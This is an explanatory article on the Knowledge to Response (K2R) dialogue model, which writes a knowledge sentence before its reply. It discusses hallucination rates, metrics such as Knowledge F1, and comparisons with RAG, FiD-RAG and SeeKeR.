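# Reason First, Then Respond: the Knowledge to Response (K2R) dialogue model of Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues

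## What problem did Shuster's retrieval work leave unsolved?

*Reason first, then respond*, a paper by Leonard Adolphs, Kurt Shuster, Jack Urbanek, Arthur Szlam and Jason Weston, presents a chatbot model called Knowledge to Response (K2R). The model first writes a piece of knowledge relevant to the conversation, then uses both that text and the conversation to write its reply. The group posted the paper in November 2021 and published a revised version in December 2022 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on language processing. Adolphs, of ETH Zürich, did the work as an intern at Facebook AI Research, which had become Meta AI by the time the revised version came out. Shuster worked at the same laboratory and had led the research that K2R builds on, an April 2021 study of whether chatbots make fewer factual errors when they can look things up.

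Hallucinations are factually wrong statements that a model produces, usually in fluent and plausible form. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. When a user asks about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University, GPT-3 describes him as a former Go champion who works at Google/DeepMind and credits him with several prizes. Cho himself pointed out the false statements to Shuster's group.

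### The model and the conversations

Most of the April experiments use BART-Large, an encoder-decoder model with 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The encoder turns the input text into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The decoder writes the output one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written to compute a probability for every possible next token. BART's developers trained it to restore damaged passages from Wikipedia and books, so its parameters hold some factual knowledge, but nobody can look up or correct individual facts there.

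The usual metric for such a model is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a reply that a human wrote. It is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the reply. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is a poor guide to whether a reply is true, because a reply with the wrong year may differ from a correct one by a single token.

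For conversations, the group used Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW). In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers to chat about 1,365 topics, from Gouda cheese to Arnold Schwarzenegger. Shuster was one of the three joint first authors. One worker, the apprentice, plays a curious learner. The other, the wizard, sees Wikipedia passages that a simple word-matching search has picked out for the current turn. Before replying, the wizard selects the one sentence the reply will rest on, called the gold knowledge, or chooses to use none. Dinan and colleagues told wizards to work the sentence into an engaging reply rather than parrot it. The dataset has 22,311 conversations. They set aside 58 topics that occur only in the test data, so a model cannot draw on training conversations about them.

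### Three ways to combine documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) generates text from both the input and documents fetched from a collection. In the April study, the collection was all of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turns the conversation into a vector, compares it with a stored vector for every passage, and returns the closest matches, five in most of the experiments. Each passage then goes into the encoder along with the conversation. The designs differ in how they merge the passages into one reply.

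RAG-Sequence computes the probability of a whole reply separately for each passage, then averages these probabilities, weighted by the passages' retrieval scores. RAG-Token averages at every token, so one word can come mainly from one passage and the next word from another.

A small invented case makes the consequence visible. Suppose the retriever returns passages on two footballers, with a weight of 0.5 each. One man was born in 1977 in France, the other in 1985 in Portugal. With either passage as input, the model gives 0.9 to the year and 0.9 to the country in that passage, and 0.1 to the other man's. Under RAG-Sequence the false combination "1977, Portugal" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, against 0.41 for the true "1977, France". Under RAG-Token each year and each country averages out at 0.5, so the false combination gets 0.25, exactly as much as the true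 one. (The arithmetic leaves out any influence of the year on the choice of country.)

Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) encodes each passage separately with the conversation, then joins the encodings so the decoder can attend to all of them at once. Plain FiD never trains its retriever on the task, so Shuster and colleagues trained a retriever inside a RAG model and then used it in FiD. They called this combination FiD-RAG. On WoW test conversations about familiar topics, it raised Knowledge F1, a score for the use of relevant knowledge, from 21.5 with FiD to 29.6.

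### Measuring knowledge by word overlap

The group introduced Knowledge F1 (KF1) and one other measure because scores on the standard ones could rise without any better use of facts. A model with Wikipedia passages in its input might simply learn to copy common words from them. The standard F1 counts the words that a model's reply shares with the human wizard's reply, while KF1 counts the words that the reply shares with the gold knowledge.

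The calculation is the same in both cases. If a reply has 8 words and a knowledge sentence has 12, with 5 words in common, precision is 5/8 and recall is 5/12. F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 5 / (8 + 12) = 0.5, or 50 on the percentage scale the papers use. Rare F1 counts only infrequent words, those in the lower half of the dataset's cumulative frequency distribution. It needs no gold knowledge, so researchers can compute it for any dialogue dataset.

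A higher KF1 does not always mean a better reply. A model that recited the gold sentence word for word would score 100, but its replies would be dull. The human wizards' own replies score 35.9 on the validation data. On the same data, BART-Large without retrieval reached an F1 of 21.0 and a KF1 of 17.7, while RAG-Token with five passages reached 22.5 and 26.0. Retrieval thus hardly changed how closely the replies resembled human ones, but it brought in much more of the relevant knowledge. When the group gave BART the gold sentence itself, KF1 rose to 61.2.

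Some of that remaining gap comes from the retriever. After training, the gold sentence was among the five retrieved passages for only 36.8% of turns on familiar topics and 33.7% on unseen ones. A miss doesn't necessarily make the reply false, since another passage may contain a different fact that fits the conversation just as well. A reply that uses such a fact gets little credit under KF1, which is a reason to treat the metric as a stand-in for human judgement rather than a measure of truth.

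Larger generators did not close the gap either. Shuster and colleagues compared three sizes of BlenderBot, a model pre-trained on online discussions, using the same retrieval design for each. As the model grew from 90 million to 3 billion parameters, perplexity on familiar topics fell from 13.4 to 8.2, but KF1 also fell, from 23.9 to 20.2. The group guessed that the largest model relied on its fluency at the expense of the documents.

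### What the human judges found

For the main test, researchers from the group's own laboratory judged 100 replies from each model, all on unseen topics. They saw the conversation, the human reply, the gold knowledge and the retrieved passage that overlapped most with the model's reply. They judged whether each reply made sense, both on its own and in context, whether it was engaging, whether it contained some correct knowledge, and whether some of it was factually wrong or an "admixture of ideas".

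| Model | Passages | Consistent | Engaging | Knowledgeable | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | none | 81.8% | 85.5% | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 80.2% | 71.2% | 94.9% | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 87.0% | 81.9% | 88.7% | 21.5% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 90.1% | 78.0% | 96.1% | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 87.6% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 19.8% |

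The drop from 68.2% to 7.9% means that almost nine in ten of the hallucinated replies disappeared. In a test conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART alone replied that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token correctly replied that he was born in 1977 and is a French coach and former player.

Judges from outside the laboratory would have been more convincing, though it is hard to see how bias could explain a drop that large. The smaller differences are less certain because, with 100 replies per model, each rate has a margin of error of roughly five to nine points either way. The figures therefore don't show whether FiD-RAG is really better than RAG-Sequence. The rise from 7.9% to 19.8% when FiD-RAG gets 25 passages instead of 5 is probably real. RAG-Token's rate also rose, from 17.0% to 21.5%, though that rise alone could be chance.

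The automatic scores support the finding about the number of passages. On familiar topics, FiD-RAG's KF1 fell from 27.7 with 5 passages to 21.2 with 25 and 15.9 with 100, the last of which is lower than BART's score with no passages. RAG-Sequence, which never mixes passages within a reply, stayed at about 27.8 from 5 passages to 50. Perplexity did not reveal the problem for RAG-Token, since on unseen topics it improved slightly, from 13.4 to 13.0, as the number of passages rose from 5 to 25.

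Across the nine models that the judges rated, KF1 had a correlation of −0.95 with hallucination, compared with −0.55 for ordinary F1. Shuster and colleagues recommend KF1 and Rare F1 on this basis. But nine models is a small sample, and BART's hallucination rate is so far from the others that it must account for much of the correlation. A RAG-Token model with an extra step for re-ranking the passages is also a clear exception. Its KF1 on unseen topics was nearly the same as RAG-Sequence's (24.4 and 24.6), but it hallucinated in 20.9% of its replies, more than twice as often as RAG-Sequence.

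Retrieval also made replies less engaging. The judges found 85.5% of BART's replies engaging, compared with 71.2% of RAG-Sequence's. Shuster and colleagues call the drops slight and attribute them to replies that stick too closely to the retrieved text.

### The failures that remained

Adolphs and colleagues describe two ways in which models with retrieval still fail. A model may merge parts of several documents into one false reply, or it may ignore the documents and give a generic reply that would fit almost any conversation. The researchers say this is perhaps because a one-step model, which goes straight from the conversation and any retrieved documents to the reply, has too much to do at once, since it must both find the relevant fact and phrase it as a natural contribution to the chat.

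The April results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Hallucination was more common in RAG-Token than in RAG-Sequence, and in the designs that combine passages, it increased with the number of passages. But the judges' question didn't separate plain errors from mixtures of facts, so the figures don't show how many false replies came from mixing. As for generic replies, FiD-RAG gave correct knowledge in 96.1% of its replies with 5 passages and 81.4% with 25.

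*Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) gives examples of both failures. In its system, from July 2021, an encoder-decoder reads the conversation and writes a search query, a search engine returns web pages, and a separate FiD-style model uses them to write the reply. One reply credited the singer Bruno Mars with work on Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow". The model had mixed up the evidence in its sources, as Mars had recorded with Cardi B, but on other songs. In other conversations, the correct knowledge was available but the model still gave a generic reply. Crowdworkers who chatted with the system marked 5.3% of its replies as factually incorrect, against 7.1% for a model without search, a difference that could be chance with about 750 replies per model. Both rates are far below the 68.2% that Shuster and colleagues reported for BART, probably in part because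 the crowdworkers had no gold knowledge to check against.

Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that generating the search query was already a separate first step. Dinan and colleagues had gone further in one respect in 2018, with a two-stage model in which one network picked a single Wikipedia sentence and another, trained separately, wrote the reply. But their best selector chose the same sentence as the human wizard only about a quarter of the time, and its wrong choices carried over into the reply.

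Komeili and colleagues also tried to make a single model use more of the knowledge in its documents. For part of its training, they had it write out, instead of the reply, the sentences that the human wizard had selected. When these examples made up 75% of the training mix, KF1 rose from 6.9 to 9.5, but F1 against the human replies fell from 17.9 to 11.4. The model used more of the knowledge but got worse at conversation, presumably because both kinds of training affected the same reply.

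## How does K2R turn a conversation into a reply?

K2R avoids this conflict by giving the knowledge a text of its own, separate from the reply. Let x be the conversation so far, k the knowledge sequence and y the reply. A one-step model learns p(y | x), the probability of each possible reply given the conversation. K2R learns two distributions instead:

- the knowledge model learns p(k | x)
- the response model learns p(y | x, k)

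The knowledge model and the response model are both encoder-decoders. The knowledge model reads the conversation and writes k. The program then adds k to the conversation, between special tokens that mark it as knowledge, and the response model writes the reply from the combined text. In the standard version for Wizard of Wikipedia, the knowledge model is a RAG-Token model with access to Wikipedia, and the response model is an ordinary BART-Large with no retriever. The response model therefore works from one short piece of knowledge instead of the several passages that a one-step RAG model uses.

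Summing p(k | x) × p(y | x, k) over every possible knowledge sequence k would in principle give p(y | x). K2R instead uses a single k. The reply then can't merge two knowledge sequences, but if k is wrong, the response model has only the conversation and its own parameters to rely on. The knowledge model can still mix passages because it averages over them at every token, as in the example of the two footballers, so it could write a false k from two true passages.

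### One conversation, step by step

In a test conversation, the apprentice says they just got a husky puppy. The wizard replies that huskies are known among sled dogs for their fast pulling style, and the apprentice guesses that they are working dogs in the north. From this, the knowledge model generated "Huskies are used in sled dog racing." The response model then generated "Yes, they are used for sled racing."

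The human wizard had picked a different fact, that sled dogs hauled supplies in Arctic areas that were hard to reach by other means. KF1 compares K2R's reply with that gold sentence. The reply has seven words and the gold sentence has 19, and they share only "sled" and "for", so KF1 is 2 × 2 / (7 + 19) = 0.15. To check whether a reply follows K2R's own knowledge sequence, Adolphs and colleagues added Predicted Knowledge F1 (PKF1), which applies the same formula to the reply and k. Here, k also has seven words and shares four with the reply ("are", "used", "sled" and "racing"), so PKF1 is 2 × 4 / (7 + 7) = 0.57. PKF1 is higher than KF1 because the reply follows the knowledge that K2R wrote instead of the wizard's fact.

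This conversation is a better illustration of the mechanism than evidence for it, because BART gave almost the same reply without a knowledge step or retrieval. The one-step RAG model did too, but added that huskies are "an ever-changing cross-breed of the fastest dogs".

### Training with knowledge that is always right

The gold sentences in Wizard of Wikipedia provide training data for both parts. The researchers trained the knowledge model to generate the gold sentence from the conversation, and the response model to generate the wizard's reply from the conversation and the gold sentence. They trained the two separately, starting from pre-trained models, on up to four graphics processors for up to 48 hours.

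After training, there is no gold sentence to put in the input, so the response model has to use whatever the knowledge model writes. Researchers call this kind of mismatch exposure bias, a term that usually refers to single tokens. As *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023) explains, a language model in training predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, but in use it has to continue from its own output, where one early mistake can lead to more. *NewsDialogues* (2023), which describes a chatbot for discussing the news, applies the term to the same gap as in K2R, between true knowledge in training and predicted knowledge in use. To address this, the chatbot samples several pieces of knowledge, writes a reply from each, and uses a ranking model to pick the best reply.

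The mismatch makes K2R's response model overconfident. During training, the knowledge in its input was always the sentence that the human had used, so it learned to put nearly all its probability on replies that repeat that knowledge. This overconfidence raises perplexity when the knowledge is wrong by much more than it lowers perplexity when the knowledge is correct. For example, a hypothetical reply of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a perplexity of 10. If correct knowledge raises the probability of one token to 1, perplexity falls to 8.9. If wrong knowledge cuts that token's probability to 0.0001, perplexity rises to 14.1.

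On familiar topics, K2R's perplexity was 17.9, compared with 11.5 for the one-step RAG model and 14.7 for BART without retrieval. The same response model had a perplexity of 8.1 when given the gold sentences. The weak point is therefore the predicted knowledge, which by this measure was worse on average than no knowledge.

A model with high perplexity can still reply well, because many facts can suit the same turn. In one conversation, the apprentice imagined the scenery and blue skies on a train journey. The wizard chose a sentence about *Blue Skies*, a 1946 musical film, while the knowledge model wrote that the sky looks blue because of Rayleigh scattering. A reply based on the model's sentence would be true and arguably more relevant, but given that sentence, the response model would have assigned very little probability to the wizard's words about the film.

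### Variants for other data and smaller models

Most dialogue datasets don't record what knowledge a speaker used. For these, Adolphs and colleagues used a random noun phrase from the human reply as the knowledge. They tried this on LightWild, a set of more than 40,000 conversations from a fantasy text adventure game. In one conversation, a farmer at the top of a tall tree has just admired the view when a chameleon asks how he is. The knowledge model wrote "the view", and the response model had the farmer say he was well and that the view was beautiful. BART alone had him say politely that he was well, but didn't mention the view.

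A noun phrase like this is a topic rather than a fact, so it can't make a reply more accurate. It did make the replies slightly more like the human ones, with an F1 of 16.6 compared with 15.4 for BART. Perplexity again got worse, rising from 16.8 to 25.7. This is to be expected, because every phrase in training came from the reply that the response model had to produce, so the model learned to treat the phrase as part of the reply.

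Another variant uses one set of parameters for both steps. The model writes a reply if the input contains text between the knowledge tokens, and otherwise writes the knowledge. According to their project page, Adolphs and colleagues trained it on two equally weighted tasks built from the same Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, with the gold sentence as the target in one task and part of the input in the other. The input therefore indicates which of the two to write, unlike in the earlier experiment by Komeili's group, where a single model learned to write knowledge in place of some of its replies.

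Sharing the parameters roughly halves the size of the system but slightly reduces how much knowledge its replies use. KF1 fell from 29.2 with two models to 27.3, and PKF1 from 76.4 to 67.8, while F1 rose from 21.3 to 22.0. On LightWild, the shared model had an F1 of 16.3, still above BART's 15.4. The group takes this as proof that K2R's improvement there doesn't come just from having more parameters. The comparison does rule out that explanation, although K2R still does more computation per reply because it generates two texts.

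### Adjusting how much the reply depends on the knowledge

The third variant, confidence conditioning, deals with the overconfidence directly. For each training example, the group drew a random number p between 0 and 1. They kept the gold knowledge with probability p and otherwise replaced it with randomly chosen knowledge. They also included a score in the input, equal to 10 × p rounded to a whole number.

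Suppose the draw for the husky turn is p = 0.7. There is then a 70% chance that the input keeps the sentence about hauling supplies, and a 30% chance that it contains an unrelated sentence, perhaps about Gouda cheese. The input includes the number 7 in both cases, and the target is still the wizard's reply. Over many examples, about 70% of the knowledge with a score of 7 is genuine, so the response model can learn how far to rely on it. (An appendix to the paper has p as the probability of replacing the knowledge, but this must be a slip, since a higher score would then mean less reliable knowledge.)

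In the invented 20-token reply, this would limit the damage from wrong knowledge. A model that gives 70% weight to its prediction with the knowledge and 30% to its prediction without it would assign the affected token a probability of about 0.03 rather than 0.0001, reducing the perplexity from 14.1 to 10.6.

Dinan and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea in 2018. Their "knowledge dropout" hid the knowledge from the model in a fraction of training examples, which made the model more resilient to badly chosen sentences but gave no way to adjust it afterwards. With K2R, a person sets the score when using the model. The score doesn't estimate whether a particular knowledge sequence is correct, and the K2R experiments used the same score for every turn.

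| Score | Perplexity | F1 | KF1 | PKF1 | Perplexity with gold knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 22.6 | 26.4 | 57.0 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 13.9 | 22.4 | 27.2 | 64.2 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 27.2 | 66.8 | 8.2 |
| None (standard K2R) | 17.9 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 76.4 | 8.1 |

Raising the score from 0 to 10 increased PKF1 from 37.9 to 66.8 and KF1 from 22.4 to 27.2, while perplexity rose only from 13.6 to 14.3. Most of the gain in KF1 came between 0 and 2, and there was none between 6 and 10. Even at 10, the replies followed the knowledge less closely than those of standard K2R. One likely reason is that half the knowledge in this kind of training is random. Another is that only about one example in twenty gets a score of 10, which requires p to be at least 0.95. Perplexity stayed above the one-step RAG model's 11.5 at every setting.

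The response model can still use knowledge that has a score of 0. When given gold knowledge with that score, its perplexity was 9.2, far better than the 14.7 of BART with no knowledge. Knowledge scored 0 was almost always random in training, so the safest policy would have been to ignore it. The model has probably learned to judge knowledge partly by how well it fits the conversation. This helps it reject random sentences, but it is less useful in practice because the knowledge model's mistakes are usually on topic.

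On LightWild, the score had much the same effect. As it rose from 0 to 10, the share of replies that contained the predicted phrase grew from 59.5% to 99.0%, and perplexity increased from 18.5 to 22.3. F1 stayed between 16.2 and 16.4.

### What "reason" means in the title

The paper's abstract rightly puts "reasoning step" in quotation marks. The knowledge model needs some inference to work out what the conversation calls for and find a fact that fits. But its output is a single sentence or phrase, and its training data doesn't require it to derive a conclusion from several premises. When the apprentice later mentioned that the husky was just a pet, the knowledge model reproduced a Wikipedia sentence about huskies as pets word for word, the same one the wizard had chosen. According to Adolphs and colleagues, such copying is common when a conversation has a clear direction and Wikipedia has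 a closely matching sentence.

Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, describe the knowledge step more modestly. Their system, SeeKeR, adds an internet search to K2R's two steps, and they call its knowledge step "essentially a 'copy' task", where the hard part is choosing what to copy. Most of what K2R does before responding on Wizard of Wikipedia could also fairly be called looking up information rather than reasoning.

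A month before K2R appeared, *Think Before You Speak* (Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021; published at ACL 2022) proposed a model with the same two-part structure. This model also writes knowledge based on the conversation and then uses both to write a reply, but the knowledge is common sense that people normally leave unsaid. For example, if someone wants to buy flowers for his wife, the model might write that a rose is a type of flower before it suggests red roses.

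Zhou and colleagues took this knowledge from ConceptNet, a database of simple relations between concepts, without human annotation. They looked for relations that connect a word in one turn with a word in the next, so the training labels depend on the reply that the model has to learn, as with K2R's noun phrases. The trained model writes the knowledge without looking anything up, and 44% of what it wrote was not in ConceptNet. Human judges found that about 85% of the knowledge made sense and was relevant, and that the replies used about 77% of it.

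In *Think Before You Speak*, separate models for knowledge and replies wrote more relevant knowledge than a single shared model (about 90% compared with 86%) but gave poorer replies. The researchers suggest that learning both tasks together may help. In K2R, the separate models scored higher on KF1 and the shared model scored higher on F1. This may be the same trade-off, though the differences in K2R are small.

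"Reasoning" soon came to mean something different from what either system does. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt can lead a large model to write a series of steps that build on each other. In one example, the steps calculate that two cans of three tennis balls contain six balls, then add those to the five that a man already has. K2R's knowledge sequence instead supplies one piece of information for the reply, and the model learns to write it through training rather than from examples in a prompt.

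## Does writing the knowledge first reduce hallucination?

Writing the knowledge first reduced hallucination in the main test. Adolphs and colleagues asked expert annotators to judge each model's replies to the first 100 turns of the Wizard of Wikipedia test conversations on unseen topics, using the same four questions as the April 2021 study. The one-step model was a RAG-Token model, the type K2R also uses to write its knowledge.

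| Model | Consistent | Engaging | Knowledgeable | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 65% | 52% | 32% | 64% |
| One-step RAG | 81% | 66% | 94% | 16% |
| K2R | 80% | 53% | 92% | 7% |

K2R hallucinated less than half as often as the one-step model. 92% of K2R's replies still contained some correct knowledge, so vaguer replies don't explain the drop. In one conversation, the apprentice asked what IQ a genius has. The one-step model replied that it is "the average of the IQs of all geniuses". K2R's knowledge model wrote that genius has no scientifically precise definition, and its response model replied that it wasn't sure, but there was no precise definition.

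Writing the knowledge first also made the replies duller. Annotators found 53% of K2R's replies engaging, the same as BART's, compared with 66% of the one-step model's. (The paper's text gives K2R and BART one point more than its table does.) A likely reason is that K2R repeats its knowledge too closely. When the response model was given the gold sentence, its replies scored a KF1 of 68.6, while the human wizards, working from the same kind of sentence, scored 35.9 on the validation data.

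### How certain is the difference?

Adolphs and colleagues report no significance test, but the published percentages are enough for a rough one. If both models hallucinated equally often, a gap of at least 9 points between two independent samples of 100 would occur about 5% of the time (p ≈ 0.05), or 8% with a continuity correction, which makes the test more cautious. The true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about 18 points. The same test without the correction gives p ≈ 0.06 for the loss of engagingness, so the evidence that engagingness fell is about as strong as the evidence that hallucination did.

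The samples weren't independent, because both models replied to the same turns. A better test would use only the turns where one model hallucinated and the other didn't, but the paper doesn't give those counts. The p-value would be 0.004 if the one-step model also hallucinated on all seven turns where K2R did, and 0.09 if it hallucinated on none of them. Consecutive turns also tend to come from the same conversation, so 100 of them cover far fewer than 100 topics.

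The automatic scores point the same way on knowledge, but not on similarity to the human replies.

| Topics | Model | KF1 | F1 | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | One-step RAG | 26.1 | 22.6 | 17.7 |
| Familiar | K2R | 29.2 | 21.3 | 17.7 |
| Unseen | One-step RAG | 22.7 | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| Unseen | K2R | 24.3 | 19.2 | 15.0 |

Adolphs and colleagues describe K2R as roughly on par with the one-step model on F1 and Rare F1, which is fair for familiar topics. On unseen topics, which they report in an appendix, K2R scored lower on both, and its lead on KF1 was only 1.6 points. That lead is also unstable, since it was 3.6 points on the validation data for unseen topics.

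K2R's difficulty with new topics comes from the knowledge model. When given gold sentences, the response model had almost the same KF1 on familiar topics (68.6) as on unseen ones (69.1), so it uses unfamiliar facts about as well as familiar ones.

### A one-step model that did about as well

Adolphs and colleagues also write that K2R hallucinated less than any model in the April 2021 study. The closest was FiD-RAG with five passages, at 7.9%. With 100 replies per model, the gap between that and K2R's 7% is about one reply, and the two figures come from separate rounds of judging. The rounds clearly differed in some ways, since judges found 85.5% of BART's replies engaging in April but only 52% in the later round. The hallucination rates were closer, at 68.2% and 64% for BART and 17.0% and 16% for RAG-Token. If the rounds are comparable on hallucination, K2R and FiD-RAG hallucinated about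 equally often.

FiD-RAG was slightly ahead of K2R on most of the automatic scores. Shuster and colleagues reported that FiD-RAG had a KF1 of 29.6 on familiar topics and 27.8 on unseen ones, while K2R had 29.2 and 24.3. F1 was nearly the same on familiar topics (21.1 for FiD-RAG, 21.3 for K2R), but on unseen topics FiD-RAG scored 20.4 and K2R 19.2. Writing the knowledge first probably improved on RAG-Token, but FiD-RAG had already brought a similar improvement by combining passages better, without a separate step. The two methods might work well together, but Adolphs and colleagues didn't try FiD-RAG as the knowledge model on this dataset.

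### Did the gain come from the extra labels?

K2R's training data also included the sentence that the wizard had chosen for each turn, while the one-step model's included only the wizard's reply. The gain may therefore come from these labels and not from the order of the steps. The shared-parameter variant, with a KF1 of 27.3, shows that K2R doesn't need two models to get its lead, but it trained on the same gold sentences, so its result doesn't show whether the labels or the order caused the gain.

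Two earlier experiments used the labels with one-step models. In April 2021, Shuster and colleagues trained a retriever to pick out the gold sentences, in place of its usual training on question answering, and then used it in a RAG-Token model. On the validation data, KF1 rose from 26.0 to 26.2 on familiar topics and from 22.7 to 24.4 on unseen ones. When they added the gold sentences to the usual training instead, the scores were 25.8 and 23.0. K2R reached 30.6 and 26.2. Using the labels only to train the retriever therefore explains little of K2R's gain on familiar topics, and perhaps up to half of it on unseen ones.

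But those labels only taught the retriever which passages to fetch, whereas K2R's knowledge model learns which sentence in a passage matters. Komeili's group did train the generator on such sentences, in place of some of its replies, and F1 fell sharply as KF1 rose. K2R lost much less F1. Plausibly, the labels supply much of the extra knowledge, and the separate step lets the model learn from them without losing its ability to hold a conversation. Nobody has tested this directly with a one-step model that learns from the same labels and still writes ordinary replies.

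### What the human replies taught the response model

The response model learned from the wizards' replies, which often go beyond the knowledge they are based on. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists compare 200 human replies from the training data with the knowledge shown for that turn. The linguists found unsupported content in 62% of the replies, with no support at all in 19.7% and a mix of supported and unsupported statements in 42.3%. Crowdworkers who checked 4,000 replies found unsupported content in 74.4%.

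Dziri and colleagues count anything that the knowledge doesn't support, even if it is true, so these figures are not error rates. About half of what they counted consisted of personal opinions, feelings and experiences. In the conversation about blue skies, for instance, the wizard mentions once taking the Royal Blue train from New York to Washington. That may be true when a person says it, but it is false when said by a chatbot that has learned to talk in the same way.

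Models trained on these replies mostly made the problem worse. GPT-2 included unsupported content in 81.2% of its replies and a model based on BART in 68.5%. A third model, CTRL, used control tokens to steer it towards supported statements, which lowered the rate to 36.0%. But 42% of its replies were "uncooperative", meaning the knowledge supported them but they didn't fit the conversation. Most of these copied large parts of the knowledge. K2R seems to have a milder form of the same tradeoff, with fewer errors but less engaging replies.

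K2R's knowledge model avoids this problem because it trains on Wikipedia sentences. The response model still learns the wizards' habit of adding things, so its reply can include an invented detail even when the knowledge sequence is correct.

### SeeKeR: adding an internet search

In SeeKeR, which Shuster, Adolphs and four colleagues presented in March 2022, a single encoder-decoder with 2.7 billion parameters runs three times for each reply. Special tokens in the input tell it which task to do:

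1. It reads the conversation and writes a search query. The program sends this to the Bing search engine and keeps five of the resulting pages.
2. It reads the conversation and the pages, using the Fusion-in-Decoder design, and writes out the most relevant phrases or sentences.
3. It reads the conversation and this knowledge, and writes the reply.

Shuster and colleagues taught the first task with 42,306 search queries that people had written during conversations. For the second, they combined the gold knowledge from two dialogue datasets with several question-answering datasets. Where a dataset had full-sentence answers but no marked source, they used the document sentence that overlapped most with the answer, and dropped the example if the overlap was below an F1 of 0.5. Ordinary chat data had no source to mark, so the target was a name or thing that appeared in both the conversation and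 the reply, much like K2R's noun phrases.

Crowdworkers then held 100 short conversations with each model and rated about 800 replies per model. The main comparison was with BlenderBot 2, an earlier chatbot from the same laboratory that also searches the internet but writes its reply directly from the pages it finds. SeeKeR was factually incorrect in 3.94% of its turns and BlenderBot 2 in 4.21%, a difference of about two turns in 800, which the paper doesn't mark as significant. Crowdworkers rated 46.5% of SeeKeR's turns as knowledgeable, clearly more than the 27.9% for BlenderBot 2.

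SeeKeR differed from BlenderBot 2 in its pre-training as well as its knowledge step. BlenderBot was pre-trained only on Reddit discussions, while SeeKeR's pre-training added about 100 billion tokens of other text, largely from the web. The group also rebuilt both older chatbots with the new pre-training, and the results, in an appendix to the paper, help separate the effects of the two differences.

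| Model | Search | Knowledge step | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | no | no | 36.17% | 9.14% | 78.72% |
| BlenderBot 1, new pre-training | no | no | 36.25% | 4.84% | 79.22% |
| BlenderBot 2 | yes | no | 27.88% | 4.21% | 83.52% |
| BlenderBot 2, new pre-training | yes | no | 67.92% | 4.49% | 76.03% |
| SeeKeR | yes | yes | 46.49% | 3.94% | 90.41% |

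The new pre-training nearly halved BlenderBot 1's errors without search or a knowledge step. Among the versions with the new pre-training, the one with search had almost twice as many knowledgeable turns as the one without it, and about the same error rate. SeeKeR's further drop from 4.49% to 3.94% could easily be due to chance. SeeKeR also talked about facts less often than the rebuilt BlenderBot 2, so it had fewer opportunities to be wrong. It had 8.5 incorrect turns for every 100 knowledgeable ones, compared with 6.6 for BlenderBot 2.

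The large difference is in engagingness, where SeeKeR led by 14 points. K2R's result on Wizard of Wikipedia was the opposite. The knowledge step may not be the cause, since SeeKeR also trained on a different mix of tasks. A version with separate, smaller BART models for the query and the knowledge had nearly the same error rate (3.97%), but crowdworkers found only 75.1% of its replies engaging. The quality of the models that carry out the steps evidently has a large effect on how engaging the conversation is.

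The low error rates in these conversations also depend on what the raters noticed. In a second experiment, annotators checked each text with an internet search and found far more errors. Shuster and colleagues took 100 subjects from the news of January 2022 and had models continue the prompt "In recent developments we have learned the following about [subject]". They built SeeKeR from GPT-2 for this test, so the two models had the same architecture and size.

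| Model | Parameters | Some true information | Hallucination | Mentions recent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 14% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 58% | 62% | 4% |
| SeeKeR (GPT-2 XL) | 1.5 billion | 43% | 58% | 15% |

SeeKeR did better than GPT-2, but its 4-point lead over GPT-3 could easily be chance. Neither GPT model could look anything up, and the prompts were about recent news, so the comparison mainly measures the value of search. The experiment had no version with search but without the knowledge step. Adding "January 2022" to SeeKeR's queries, without changing anything else, lowered its hallucination rate from 58% to 51%. The lowest rate, 42%, came from a larger SeeKeR that used the new pre-training and was trained on both dialogue and text completion.

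A system that writes its knowledge first can still wrongly combine two facts, even when both come from a single document, though a separate knowledge step should prevent this kind of error. SeeKeR, for example, credited the critic Terry Teachout with *The New Jim Crow*, a book by Michelle Alexander, because a retrieved page mentioned books by both.

### Evidence from later models

The effect of a separate step in K2R or SeeKeR is hard to isolate from the effects of training data and model size. Later models can follow written instructions, so researchers can add or remove a step without retraining. In *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models* (2024; presented at COLING in January 2025), Finch and Choi compared GPT-3.5's replies with and without a separate selection step. For each of 100 conversations, another model produced ten guesses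 about the situation, such as what the speaker felt or would do next. In the implicit version, GPT-3.5 received all ten and wrote a reply. In the explicit version, it first selected the most useful guess, then used it to write a reply.

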